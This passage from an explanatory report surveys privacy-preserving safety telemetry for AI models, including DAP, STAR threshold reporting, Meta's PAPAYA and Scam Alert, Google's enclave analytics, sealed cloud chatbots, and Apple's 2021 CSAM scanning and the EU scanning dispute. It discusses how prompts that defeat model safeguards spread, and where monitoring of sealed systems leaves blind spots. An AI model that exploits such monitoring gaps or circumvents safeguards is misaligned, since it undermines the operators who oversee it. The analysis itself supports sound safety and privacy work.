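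DAP is already in use but isn't yet a standard. *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox* (Pitman, 2023) announced that a deployment in the browser was under way. *Production Multi-Party Computation via the Distributed Aggregation Protocol* (Geoghegan and Jones, 2026) reports that Divvi Up had processed billions of contributions from Firefox and other applications by June 2026. ISRG had earlier used the same general approach for Covid exposure notifications.

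Standardization has been slower. The revision history of an earlier draft, Pitman, Patton and colleagues' *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (2026), shows that the working group made its last call for comments in September 2025. That December, the group's chair asked for a revised draft and noted that the protocol depended on another unfinished document, the specification by Barnes and colleagues of the underlying cryptography. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (2026), from the IRTF, the IETF's research counterpart, records that the final poll on that specification opened on 18 October 2026. Three reviewers had registered "no objection" by 29 October.

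Geoghegan and colleagues mention that a phone could show its user what a collector wants to measure and who runs the two servers, then ask permission before sending anything. People who want the user to decide might welcome this. The earlier objection to repurposing still applies, because the same protocol can count political opinions as easily as failed summaries. The server operators could refuse such a task, but only if they knew what their servers were counting.

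### Text that becomes readable when enough phones send it

Sums work well when the safety team knows what to count. A phone can report one of ten categories of harm by sending nine zeros and a one. But a new prompt that defeats a model's safeguards has no category yet when it starts to spread, so the team needs to see the text.

Threshold reporting makes this possible by keeping a reported string unreadable to the server until a set number of devices, k, have sent it. Davidson, Genereux and colleagues (2021) describe such a system in *STAR*. Most of them worked at Brave, the browser maker, and they wanted something that small developers could afford. In their test, the server processed a million reports in about 20 seconds.

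STAR hides a secret in a curve. Suppose k = 2 and the secret is 7. The phones all use the same line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and each phone sends one point on it. A server that receives only (2, 13) cannot determine the secret, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. Once it also receives (5, 22), it can work out the line and recover the 7. A larger k requires a curve of higher degree, which takes k points to determine.

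The difficulty is getting phones that have never communicated to agree on the same curve. STAR solves this with a second server, the randomness server:

1. The phone sends the randomness server a disguised version of its string. The server combines it with a secret key and returns the result, from which the phone computes a random-looking number r. The server never learns the string, but every phone with the same string gets the same r.
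2. The phone divides r into three parts. It uses the first to make an encryption key, the second to fix a curve that hides the first part, and the third as a tag.
3. It encrypts the string, along with any extra data such as the model's version. It then sends the encrypted text, one random point on the curve and the tag to the aggregation server.
4. The aggregation server groups reports by tag. When a group has k points, the server reconstructs the curve, recovers the key and decrypts the whole group.

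Suppose someone posts a prompt on a forum that makes a phone's writing tool produce convincing bank notices. People copy it, and each phone's safety filter catches the output and submits the prompt through STAR with k = 100. The vendor can't read the reports until 100 phones have submitted the prompt. It can then change the filter for everyone without knowing who typed the prompt.

The threshold would also hide much that the vendor might want to see. A prompt that 99 people used stays hidden, as does one that a careful criminal never shares. Matching is exact, so adding a space or a victim's name produces a different tag. The phones could first strip out names and spacing, but simple rewording would still prevent a match.

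Text that passes the threshold may still be unsafe to reveal. A hundred employees might paste the same confidential memo into a summariser, or a hundred activists might paste the same leaflet. STAR hides text only when it is rare, and it cannot detect whether common text is private. Using STAR only when a safety filter fires would reduce this risk, to the extent that the filter is accurate.

The protection holds only if the two servers are independent. If they collude, they can compute the tag of any text they can guess and find every matching report, even if there is only one. They could check for a known leaflet this way, much as a scanner checks photographs against a list. They still cannot decrypt a long, unpredictable letter that fewer than k people sent.

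The aggregation server can try the same attack alone by posing as a phone and asking the randomness server about its guesses. STAR limits this by having phones collect their random numbers in one period and send their reports in the next, after the randomness server has replaced its key. The aggregation server must therefore choose its guesses before it sees any reports. It could also submit 99 copies of a guessed string and wait for one real user to send the hundredth. Davidson and colleagues say that every threshold system is open to this kind of attack, and they do not try to prevent it.

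Even below the threshold, the aggregation server can tell from the tags which reports match, and without further precautions it also sees each sender's network address. An intermediary can remove the addresses before forwarding the reports, as the company Fastly agreed to do for other Firefox data. Davidson and colleagues recommend this for ordinary diagnostics, but for catching networks of fraudulent bots they suggest keeping the link between reports and senders, so that a company can block the machines behind a matching group. A vendor could do the same for harmful prompts, and the system would then identify the people who typed them.

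## Totals computed inside secure enclaves: the Google and WhatsApp systems

Splitting answers between two servers gives accurate totals, but the servers can add up only what the phones have already counted, and the scheme depends on a partner organisation never colluding. Google and Meta have turned to enclaves instead. An enclave can decrypt the reports, sum them and add noise once to the total, which distorts it far less than having every phone add noise. An enclave can also run a language model, so phones can send it uncategorised text.

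In exchange, users have to trust the company that made the chip. Google's engineers assume that the chip maker does not collude with whoever runs the servers. They also acknowledge that current chips have known weaknesses.

### PAPAYA: the phone counts and the enclave adds

In Meta's system, PAPAYA, the phone does most of the work. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) explains that an analyst writes a query in two parts. One part runs on the phone, and the other specifies how the enclave should combine the answers and how much noise it should add. Suppose the analyst wants to know how often each version of a summariser refuses a request. Ann's phone searches its records and produces a short table, perhaps "version 12: 3 refusals". The phone uses remote attestation to check that the enclave is running the published program, then encrypts the table and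 sends it.

For each version, the enclave keeps a running total of refusals and a running total of phones. It adds 3 to the first and 1 to the second, then discards Ann's report. Once enough phones have reported, it adds noise to both totals and drops any version that too few phones reported. Meta's analysts see only the remaining noisy totals. Srinivas and colleagues limited the enclave to these steps because outsiders can audit a short program more easily than a long one.

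Each phone also screens the queries it receives. It can reject a query whose privacy settings are weaker than the limits stored on the phone, and it stops answering once it has used its daily computing allowance. The screening guards against an analyst who asks for too much detail, although Meta writes both the limits and the queries.

Meta tested PAPAYA by querying nearly 100 million Android phones about network delays. Phones reported at most twice a day, and analysts could see results within a day of writing a query. A vendor could therefore notice soon after an update that its model had started refusing harmless requests. The enclave can release partial results every few hours, but each release uses up part of the allowed ε, so the system limits the number of releases.

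### Google's system: a model in the enclave reads the text

A phone can count only what its own software recognises. Google wanted to know what people record with Recorder, a transcription app for its Pixel phones, and a simple query cannot tell a business meeting from a note to self. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, considered having a model on the phone sort the transcripts. They objected that small models would limit the quality of the results and that the extra work could slow the phone down. Their system sends the transcript to an enclave instead:

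1. The phone obtains an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in an enclave. It checks that the key service's software appears in a transparency log, a public record to which Google can add entries but whose existing entries it cannot alter. Google therefore can't secretly give one phone different software from everyone else's.
2. The phone encrypts the transcript and attaches an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the transcript, the ε and δ they must apply, and how many totals the transcript may count towards. The phone checks that the policy is in the log too.
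3. Google's ordinary servers store the encrypted transcript. The key service gives the decryption key only to an enclave running a program that the policy allows.
4. Inside that enclave, the language model Gemma 3 4B reads the transcript and assigns it a topic. The software then resets the model completely, so that nothing carries over to the next transcript.
5. The enclaves add up the topics and apply noise. Before Google can decrypt the finished totals, the key service must record which transcripts went into them.

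That record prevents Google from repeatedly using the same transcript to average out the noise. The key service stores the record with the decryption keys, so wiping one would destroy the other.

Gemma 3 4B has 4 billion parameters, about the size of the larger model that Chrome already runs on people's computers. The gain in quality over an on-device model is therefore probably small so far. Google plans to use graphics processors that support enclaves, which would allow models with more than 20 billion parameters.

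A more immediate advantage is that Google can change the question without updating any phones. In *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025), Lagzdin and Ramage explain that the noise protects the totals whatever the model looks for. Even a question designed to single out one person would not reveal that person's answer. Being able to change the question could help detect new kinds of misuse that Apple's method would miss. A model in an enclave could read a sample of requests and describe what it found, if enough of them fell into the same category to be detectable despite the noise.

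Lagzdin and Ramage also propose a use close to safety telemetry, in which a second model in the enclave could grade the summaries that Recorder's own model writes on the phone. If someone recorded a doctor's advice, the grader would have both the transcript and the summary, so it could detect a missing "not" that the user had overlooked. The developers would learn how often such errors occurred without seeing any recordings. They would still need to know the grader's error rate, because its mistakes could easily distort the total more than the noise does.

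Google can change the question the model answers, so the objection about repurposing applies here too. The access policy does not include the model's prompt, because the privacy guarantee does not depend on it. Google has published the configuration it uses for Recorder, but a phone checks how the enclave will combine the answers, not the prompt.

### What Google's guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers one upload, which may contain only part of a person's data. If Ann's phone sends five transcripts that count towards the same total at ε = 1, the limit on what the total can reveal about her weakens to ε = 5. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the Recorder results as having "user-level ε = 1", but Cheu and colleagues write that the system treats each upload separately. The two statements agree only if each phone contributes a single upload to each total. Cheu and colleagues warn that protecting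 a person's whole week, for example, requires scheduling the uploads carefully. They plan to put an identifier inside the encrypted data so that an enclave can group one person's uploads before it adds noise.

The guarantee also excludes side channels, which reveal information about the data without anyone decrypting it. The length of an encrypted transcript suggests how long the recording was. How long a program takes to run and how it uses memory can also reveal something about the data it is processing. Cheu and colleagues describe protection against these leaks as ongoing research.

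They did close a subtler leak in how the system chooses its settings. A recording about both work and health might count towards two topics, and the noise has to be large enough to hide the most that any upload can contribute. The system therefore caps the number of topics per upload. It chooses the cap by finding the 83rd percentile in a sample of uploads, which is the number of topics that 83% of them do not exceed.

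An attacker who knows that Ann's upload covers either one topic or two could add 99 fake uploads, 82 with one topic and 17 with two. When the system sorts all 100 from fewest topics to most, the 83rd has the same number of topics as Ann's. An exact percentile would therefore reveal her number, even if the attacker could only infer the percentile from the amount of noise in the results. Google's system adds noise to the percentile as well.

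Recorder sends transcripts only from users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. Like Apple's opt-in polls, the method is therefore better suited to finding malfunctions than misuse.

### Training keyboards on encrypted uploads

In September 2026 Google reported results from using the same design for federated learning, which means training a shared model on data from many devices without collecting the data for people to read. In Google's older system, each phone used its user's data to calculate changes to the model, then sent back those changes. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, in which phones upload the data itself in encrypted form and enclaves do the training.

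Many more phones contributed data under the new system. For a Japanese keyboard model, 35.5 million phones were available to the old system over 38 days, but it used data from only 8.5 million. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. This matters for safety telemetry because the old system favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular hours. A count of malfunctions with the same bias could miss a fault that mainly affected phones whose owners rarely left them charging.

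For an English model, the new system also provided stronger privacy. Google measures this with zCDP, a variant of differential privacy in which a lower number, ρ, means a stricter limit. The new model needed a ρ of 0.215, against 0.641 for the one it was meant to replace. A standard formula converts these figures to the more familiar measure:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε is about 4.7 for the new model, down from about 8.3 for the old one. This is a substantial improvement, but the formal limit on privacy loss is still weak.

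It came from better scheduling. Because the enclaves hold all the uploads before training starts, they can use each phone's data equally often and space out the uses. After 5,000 rounds of training, the old system had used some phones' data eight times, while the new one had used no phone's data more than three times. Google tried the English model on groups of 3.5 million devices and found that people typed as fast and corrected as many words as before. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

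The largest model Google has trained this way has 10 million parameters, while Apple's standard on-device model has 300 times as many. Daly and colleagues say much larger models may need graphics processors and faster communication between enclaves.

Their system also makes the training program public, because the access policy contains the whole program and enters the log. However, a developer can keep the step that processes each user's data secret, and the privacy guarantee still holds. A safety team might do this to hide its detector from criminals, but then the public could not see what the detector was built to find.

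### Scam Alert: counting warnings on WhatsApp

Scam Alert, whose design Meta described in August 2026, is the closest deployed example of safety telemetry for a local model. Once the user turns it on, a model on the phone checks WhatsApp messages from people outside the user's contacts and warns the user if one looks like a scam. Meta trained the model on scam conversations that users had reported. According to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing Scam Alert as a limited beta feature*, Scam Alert had reached only some testers of the Android app.

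The phone automatically sends two kinds of count: how many warnings the model showed, and how often the user responded by trusting the sender or by blocking and reporting. Messages leave the phone only if the user chooses to send them, either in a report or after marking a chat as trusted, when WhatsApp offers the option to share the last five messages received.

Meta's post also says that "even the fact a scam was detected" reaches its servers only if the user reports it. Taken literally, this conflicts with the automatic counts, because an encrypted warning count records the same fact. The two are compatible if Meta means that it cannot read any one phone's count.

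Scam Alert builds on PAPAYA and adds protections. WhatsApp periodically fetches a list of counting jobs when the phone is idle. Each job specifies its ε, its δ and the smallest group for which it will publish a result. The app refuses any job whose privacy protections are weaker than its built-in limits allow. It then checks the enclave's software against a public log kept by another company, and sends nothing if they do not match.

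The counts travel through an independent relay, which removes the phone's network address and cannot read the contents. WhatsApp sends them at random times so that a report's timing does not help identify its sender. An anonymous credential shows that the report comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without revealing which one. This makes it harder to flood the system with fake phones. Inside the enclaves, one program batches the reports and another merges them into running totals, suppresses results from groups that are too small, and adds noise before releasing the rest.

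Meta's post gives no values for ε, δ or the minimum group size, so readers cannot use it to calculate how strong the protection is. Meta promised to publish a detailed white paper and to let users see in the app which data their phone had sent and with what settings.

Meta also tries to show that the detector looks only for scams. Meta must publish a fingerprint of every version of the model, including trial versions, in a log before that version reaches a phone. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs the fingerprint with a key that Meta does not hold, and the phone rejects any model that does not match a signed entry. When Meta compares two versions, each phone picks its own group at random, so Meta cannot choose which users get which version.

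Meta says it publishes the model's weights so that researchers can test what it responds to. Users can also see which messages it flagged on their own phones. Publishing the weights answers part of the objection Abelson and colleagues raised to scanners, because a version that also searched for political leaflets would have to be public before anyone received it. It would not stop Meta from releasing such a version, and scammers can use the weights to revise their messages until they trigger no warning.

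The warning count should expose a broken update quickly, for instance if warnings doubled or stopped overnight. The counts of users' responses are harder to interpret. Meta wants them for measuring the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless messages that trigger a warning, but neither kind of count includes the total number of harmless messages checked. Suppose users trust the sender after 300 out of 1,000 warnings. Meta learns that they rejected 30% of the warnings, but not whether the model had checked 10,000 harmless messages or 10 million. Some of the 300 may also be real scams that fooled the user. A scam that triggers no warning isn't counted, so Meta would learn of it only if the victim reported it.

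The three systems send different things to the enclave:

| System | What the phone sends | What happens in the enclave | What a broken enclave could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPAYA | Results of a query on the phone's own records | Adding, removing small groups, adding noise | One phone's results |
| Google's system for Recorder | A full transcript | A language model picks a topic before the adding and the noise | The transcript |
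| Scam Alert | Counts of warnings and responses | Adding, removing small groups, adding noise | One phone's counts |

Google's approach lets it answer more questions, but a failure would be much worse. With Recorder, the transcript itself leaves the phone, and only the enclave ensures that Google receives nothing but totals. The transcript may also identify the speaker, even if the upload carries no name. People who would let only totals leave the device could accept Scam Alert fairly easily, since it sends only numbers.

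### When the model itself runs out of its operator's sight

Sealed servers, which handle requests too demanding for a phone, create the same monitoring problem, because the company running the model cannot read the requests even though they are in a data centre. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the phone encrypts a request so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it. Apple left out remote access and general-purpose logging, and only a fixed set of operating measurements can leave the server. This protects users from curious employees, but it also removes the tools a safety team would normally use to investigate a suspicious conversation.

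In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to apply the same privacy requirements there, on Nvidia graphics processors and Intel chips, and to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

Users may not know which requests leave their device. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that a Mac running macOS 15.4 rewrote text in a more professional tone locally but sent text to the cloud for a summary. The Mac did this without telling the user, and no setting restricted it to local models. It would have rewritten the fraudster's fake bank notice on the device and sent an honest patient's letter from the doctor to a data centre to be summarised, though Apple could not have read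 either text.

Dittmar and colleagues also describe a token that accompanies each request. Apple could eventually use the token to block abusive devices without learning who owns them, but says it does not do so yet.

Meta faces the same problem with Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to its AI model, which it announced for WhatsApp in May 2026. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, sum up the consequence as "cannot read, cannot moderate". Inside the enclave, the model can still refuse requests and separate filters can block them. The software can also temporarily suspend users who repeatedly try to get around the safeguards. But Meta sees neither the refused request nor the refusal. It cannot study what its filters miss, such as a harmful request disguised as fiction, unless a user reports the conversation.

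Christakis and Swire add that not seeing conversations may protect a company in court. Recent lawsuits against chatbot makers depend on what the company knew or should have known, so a company that monitors conversations closely creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. They expect companies with sealed systems to refer fewer cases to the police. They also suggest that courts and regulators will have to judge how a company designed its filters, because the company will have no record of how it handled individual conversations.

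An enclave that runs a chatbot could still count the chatbot's refusals and release a noisy total, as Scam Alert does with warnings. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests going further by requiring every run of a model to pass through access controls, safety filters and an audit log, without anyone reading users' chats.

OpenAI is testing a system called Private Safety Processing, which produces more specific signals for its business customers. It looks for patterns across related requests, such as repeated attempts to find a gap in the safeguards, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). OpenAI's staff receive a narrow signal about the type of activity but do not see the prompts or answers. The customer can investigate the alert in its own records, and may share those records with OpenAI to help an investigation or to appeal.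 Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, pointed out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information about it.

Anthropic has announced a scheme that sends such signals directly to the customer without needing its own staff to review them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026). In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that these methods can support strong safeguards without routine human access to conversations. Tetali lists appeals and incident handling among the remaining challenges. Both are harder when the people judging an alert cannot see what caused it.

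## The view that serious individual cases should be reported

Adding noise to a published total protects people's privacy, but it also prevents anyone from using the total to identify a person in danger. If a noisy count showed that about 400 phones held photographs of children being abused, the police would know the scale of the problem but not which children to look for. Some people therefore think the gravest harms justify an automatic report that identifies the user.

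Supporters of this view have made the argument mostly about child sexual abuse, where warnings and voluntary reports help least. A warning is no use when the phone's owner is the offender. If two offenders exchange pictures, neither will report the other, and the child may not know that the pictures exist. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) lets messaging companies search for such material. It credits the companies' reports with helping to identify and rescue victims, and adds that images can circulate for years and harm victims again.

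The European Commission says that up to 80% of criminal investigations into child sexual abuse start with reports from online companies, in a statement reproduced in CDE Almería's *La Comisión celebra el acuerdo político sobre las normas de Derecho penal*. The EPP Group, the centre-right group in the European Parliament, says in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* that up to 99% of reports come from companies' voluntary searches. Both figures are upper limits and come from supporters of scanning. Neither measures how many reports led the police to a child, but they suggest that investigators depend heavily on companies' reports.

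The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, argues that the technology for finding known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. Levy and Robinson (2022), who were senior technical officials in British intelligence, similarly concluded in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* that companies could implement client-side scanning safely in many situations. They insisted that "details matter" and that arguing in generalities would almost certainly lead to the wrong outcome. Their paper covers only child safety and does not fully analyze the security of any particular system, so it supports judging each design on its merits more than it supports scanning in general.

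### Apple's design of 2021

The most detailed design to judge is the one that Apple (2021) published in its *Security Threat Model Review* for scanning iCloud photographs. It covered only pictures on their way to Apple's servers, and a user who turned off iCloud Photos would have avoided it entirely. It worked as follows:

1. Child-safety organisations, which hold the original abuse images, compute a perceptual hash of each one. This is a short code that depends on how a picture looks, so it should stay the same when someone resizes or crops the picture. Apple's version, NeuralHash, could recognise a copy of a listed image but could not judge whether a new picture showed abuse.
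2. Apple keeps only the hashes that at least two organisations under different governments have supplied.
3. Apple disguises, or "blinds", these hashes with a secret number and builds them into the operating system. Every phone carries the list, but no phone can read it.
4. For each photograph it uploads, the phone computes the hash and creates a "safety voucher" containing a small copy of the picture under two layers of encryption.
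5. Apple's servers can open the outer layer only if the photograph matches an entry on the list.
6. They can open the inner layers only when the account has passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches.
7. A second, independent hash then checks the small copies. If it also finds matches, Apple's staff look at the pictures. If the pictures show abuse, they disable the account and report the user to a child-safety organisation, which in the United States is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

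Step 5 relies on private set intersection, a technique with which two parties can find the items their lists share without revealing the others. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) describes Apple's version as a new variant, because it reveals the shared items only when there are enough of them. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

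In outline, let α be Apple's secret number. Let H(x) be the hash of a listed image, converted into an element of a mathematical group in which powers are easy to compute but infeasible to undo. The phone's table contains P = H(x)^α for each listed image. Apple also publishes a fixed element G and L = G^α. For a photograph with hash y, the phone looks in the place where y would be if it were on the list, takes the P it finds there, picks two random numbers β and γ, and computes

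Q = H(y)^β · G^γ and S = P^β · L^γ.

The phone locks the outer layer with S and sends Q along with the voucher. Apple raises Q to the power α. If the photograph is on the list, P equals H(y)^α, so Q^α and S are both H(y)^(αβ) · G^(αγ), and the layer opens. If the photograph is not on the list, Q^α does not match S and the layer stays locked. The phone does not know α, so it cannot tell whether the photograph is on the list.

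Apple hid the key to the inner layers in a curve, as STAR does, but recovering it required many matches in one account instead of reports from many devices. Each voucher contained one point on that account's curve. Apple could still have counted matches by counting the outer layers that opened, so the phone replaced some vouchers at random with dummies. Apple could not tell these from real matches until the account passed the threshold.

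The final review answers part of Abelson and colleagues' objection that somebody might slip a political photograph's hash onto the list. Apple's reviewers would check whether a picture showed abuse, so they would reject the political photograph even though its hash was on the list. To misuse the system, a government would have to corrupt two organisations in different countries and coerce the reviewers. Apple promised to refuse any such demand. This is much better protection than a secret list and an automatic report, but the final review still depends on Apple's ability to resist a government.

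### Could 30 matches happen by accident?

Apple assumed that NeuralHash would wrongly match at most one innocent photograph in a million. In a library of 20,000 photographs, the expected number of false matches is then λ = 20,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.02. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least 30 is very close to

λ³⁰ / 30! ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁸⁴.

Apple's stated target was far less strict, at under one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) for any given account. For a library of this size, a threshold of six would have met that target. Apple says it chose 30 by assuming that every library was larger than the largest one it stored. Working backwards, 30 is about the right threshold for a library of nearly six million photographs.

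Apple based its assumed error rate of one in a million on a test that compared 100 million innocent photographs with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. Apple describes the assumption as two orders of magnitude more cautious than this result, but the test's rate was one in 33 million, so the margin is a factor of about 33 rather than 100. With a threshold of 30 matches, the discrepancy makes no practical difference.

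It matters more whether the test photographs resembled the ones people keep. Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters* objected that outsiders knew nothing about the 100 million photographs, and that a general method for comparing images need not be equally accurate on all kinds. Apple separately tested about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults, which are more likely to resemble abuse images, and found no false matches. But a sample of that size cannot rule out a rate of six in a million, six times the worst case Apple assumed. Even at that rate, the probability of 30 independent errors in 20,000 photographs would be below 10⁻⁶⁰.

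The calculation therefore allows for a much higher error rate, but not for errors that occur together. If a parent takes 40 nearly identical photographs of a baby in the bath and one happens to have the same hash as a listed image, many of the others may too. Suppose that such a series has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, that all 40 photographs match if one does, and that each counts separately towards the threshold. If a billion accounts each held one such series, about 1,000 would pass the threshold by accident. At the error rate Apple measured, about 30 would. Under Apple's target, the expected number would be less than 0.001.

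These assumptions are pessimistic because small differences between photographs can change the hash. The second hash should also reject most accidental matches, and a reviewer should reject the rest. The most likely harm to the parent is therefore that a stranger at Apple sees the baby photographs, not that the police visit.

Somebody could also cause false matches on purpose by altering harmless pictures until their hashes matched listed ones, then getting the pictures into a victim's library. The probability of accidental errors doesn't measure this risk. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security, notes that Apple added the second hash so that reviewers would see fewer false positives. An attacker would have to make harmless pictures match on both hashes to get them in front of a reviewer, who should then reject them.

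### Why Apple withdrew the plan

Apple announced the plan in August 2021 and had postponed it by early September, according to *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*. In December 2022 it dropped the plan, saying that children could be protected without companies combing through personal data and that it would focus on Communication Safety, the nudity warnings in Messages. It also announced that users could choose end-to-end encryption for their iCloud photos.

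Apple gave fuller reasons in August 2023, after Heat Initiative, an American campaign group, pressed it to find and remove known abuse images from iCloud. Erik Neuenschwander, who was responsible for user privacy and child safety at Apple, replied that scanning everybody's stored photographs would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. He said that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance and to demands for searches of encrypted messages. He also pointed out that scanning systems on other platforms had wrongly accused parents over ordinary pictures of their babies.

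In 2021 Apple answered the worry about government demands by promising to refuse them. By 2023 it cited the same worry as a reason not to build the system. Apple had come to share its critics' prediction about how others would try to use a scanner. Its cryptography had not failed, and nothing in the letter shows that the threshold was too low. Apple's view is some evidence for the prediction, since Apple would have had to refuse the demands, but it is still a prediction. Even if the prediction is right, dropping the plan meant that known abuse images could remain in iCloud unnoticed.

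### The European dispute over scanning

Apple could withdraw its own plan, but in the European Union the same question became a legal one. Since December 2020, EU confidentiality rules have covered messaging services and webmail, so companies have needed an exemption to search private messages for abuse. A temporary regulation granted one in 2021, and the EU later extended it to 3 April 2026. The searches are "voluntary" in that companies, not users, choose whether to make them.

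In May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law that would have gone further by letting the authorities order services to search for abuse, including in end-to-end encrypted messages through client-side scanning. According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), both the Parliament and the member states eventually rejected the scanning of encrypted messages. In its 2023 position, the Parliament kept compulsory searches but wanted a court to approve each one and limit it to users already linked to abuse.

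On 26 November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, removed compulsory detection from its version. Agence Europe's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reports that Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for home affairs, was disappointed that only voluntary detection remained. Opponents of the proposal were also dissatisfied. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes a critic who argued that the text would reward services that scanned and penalise those that did not, making "voluntary" searches hard to refuse.

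Talks between the three institutions began on 9 December 2025. The temporary exemption was about to run out, so the Commission proposed extending it by two years. Negotiations on the extension failed on 16 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Ten days later the Parliament rejected the proposal by 311 votes to 228, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. The head of Europol warned that day that investigations would suffer. After 3 April the companies had no legal basis for scanning.

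The EPP Group said the gap caused Europe to miss as many as 55,000 reports a day. That would be about 20 million a year, close to the 20.5 million reports NCMEC received from the whole world in 2024. The figure therefore looks much too high for the EU alone, although the true loss may still have been large.

The gap lasted less than four months. On 23 July 2026 the Council adopted a new temporary regulation, which allows voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028. It covers known images, new images and grooming, which means an adult approaching a child online to abuse them. Companies must have a person confirm a suspected new image or case of grooming before they report it, but they don't have to do this for each match with a known image. They must publish their error rates every year and give users a way to complain.

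The regulation does not apply to any message to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" matter because client-side scanning takes place before encryption. France voted for the regulation but complained that this wording was very broad, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).

Negotiators have still not agreed on the permanent law. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reports that a sixth round of talks ended in late September without a deal on private messages. According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), at least nine governments wanted to allow voluntary searches for known images, new images and grooming. Several others would have left out grooming, and some wanted only known images. The Parliament wanted searches of specific users,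 with prior approval and for known images only.

Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator, told Rudl that the Parliament was unyielding because the courts would strike down any law that allowed mass surveillance. Governments that favour wider searches answer that searching only for known images misses children whose abuse is recent. France and Hungary described grooming as a red line.

A compromise still looked difficult at the beginning of December. Ireland, which was chairing the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could let companies scan messages on users' devices before encrypting them (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments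 to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* by Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law. The IWF told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless the EU quickly reached an agreement (O’Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next round of talks is due on 8 December. If those talks fail, the temporary rules will remain in force until April 2028.

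Both sides accept that some individual cases should reach the police. They disagree about whether a company may search everyone to find those cases or only people whom a judge has reason to suspect. At least where the messages are not encrypted, the Parliament's position is close to that of Abelson and colleagues, who accept targeted searches. The Parliament's approach would lead to fewer unknown offenders being found, because somebody must suspect a person before the search begins.

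### What carries over to a local model

Apple's plan and the EU rules concern photographs and messages, not requests to a language model. Applying them to on-device AI requires a counterpart for each type of material, and the counterparts match less closely as the software's task requires more judgement.

| Target | How software finds it | Must a person confirm it before a report under the 2026 EU rules? | Possible counterpart in a local model |
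|---|---|---|---|
| Known image | Comparison with a list | No | A listed abuse photograph that a user loads into an AI image editor |
| New image | A classifier, which estimates what a picture shows | Yes | An abuse image that the model has just generated |
| Grooming | Patterns in messages and signs such as an age difference | Yes | A request for help with writing to a child |

Apple's method could work without much change only for the first row. Most harmful requests and outputs are new, because the model writes text or draws a picture from scratch each time. A list containing one fake bank notice would not catch a newly written one. A vendor could list prompts that are known to defeat a model's safeguards, but a user can reword a prompt more easily than disguise a photograph. Catching prompts with a similar meaning would require a classifier rather than a search for copies.

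Apple treated these two kinds of detector differently in 2021. A match with the list could lead to a report to the authorities, but the nudity classifier in Messages sent nothing to Apple. Apple said this greatly reduced the risk from the classifier's mistakes.

The threshold also protects people less when a classifier does the detecting. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, a user who makes 20,000 harmless requests can expect 20 false flags. Even if the errors were independent, about 2% of such users would reach a threshold of 30. Raising the threshold to 60 would then bring the risk back below one in a trillion, but a classifier's errors are not independent. A crime novelist keeps asking about poisons, and a nurse keeps asking about overdoses. If the classifier flagged 2% of the novelist's 20,000 requests, she would get 400 false flags.

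A high threshold would also miss some of the people the report is meant to find. Apple could wait for 30 matches because it was looking for collections of images. A person who wants working code to attack a browser may need only a few successful requests. A threshold low enough to catch that person would expose the novelist and the nurse even sooner.

Human review would also be harder. A reviewer who sees a photograph of a child being abused needs no further context, because possessing it is a crime almost everywhere. But a criminal and an engineer who has to fix a security flaw might both ask for code that exploits it, and could use the same words. To tell them apart, the reviewer would have to read more of the user's conversations, which would further invade the user's privacy.

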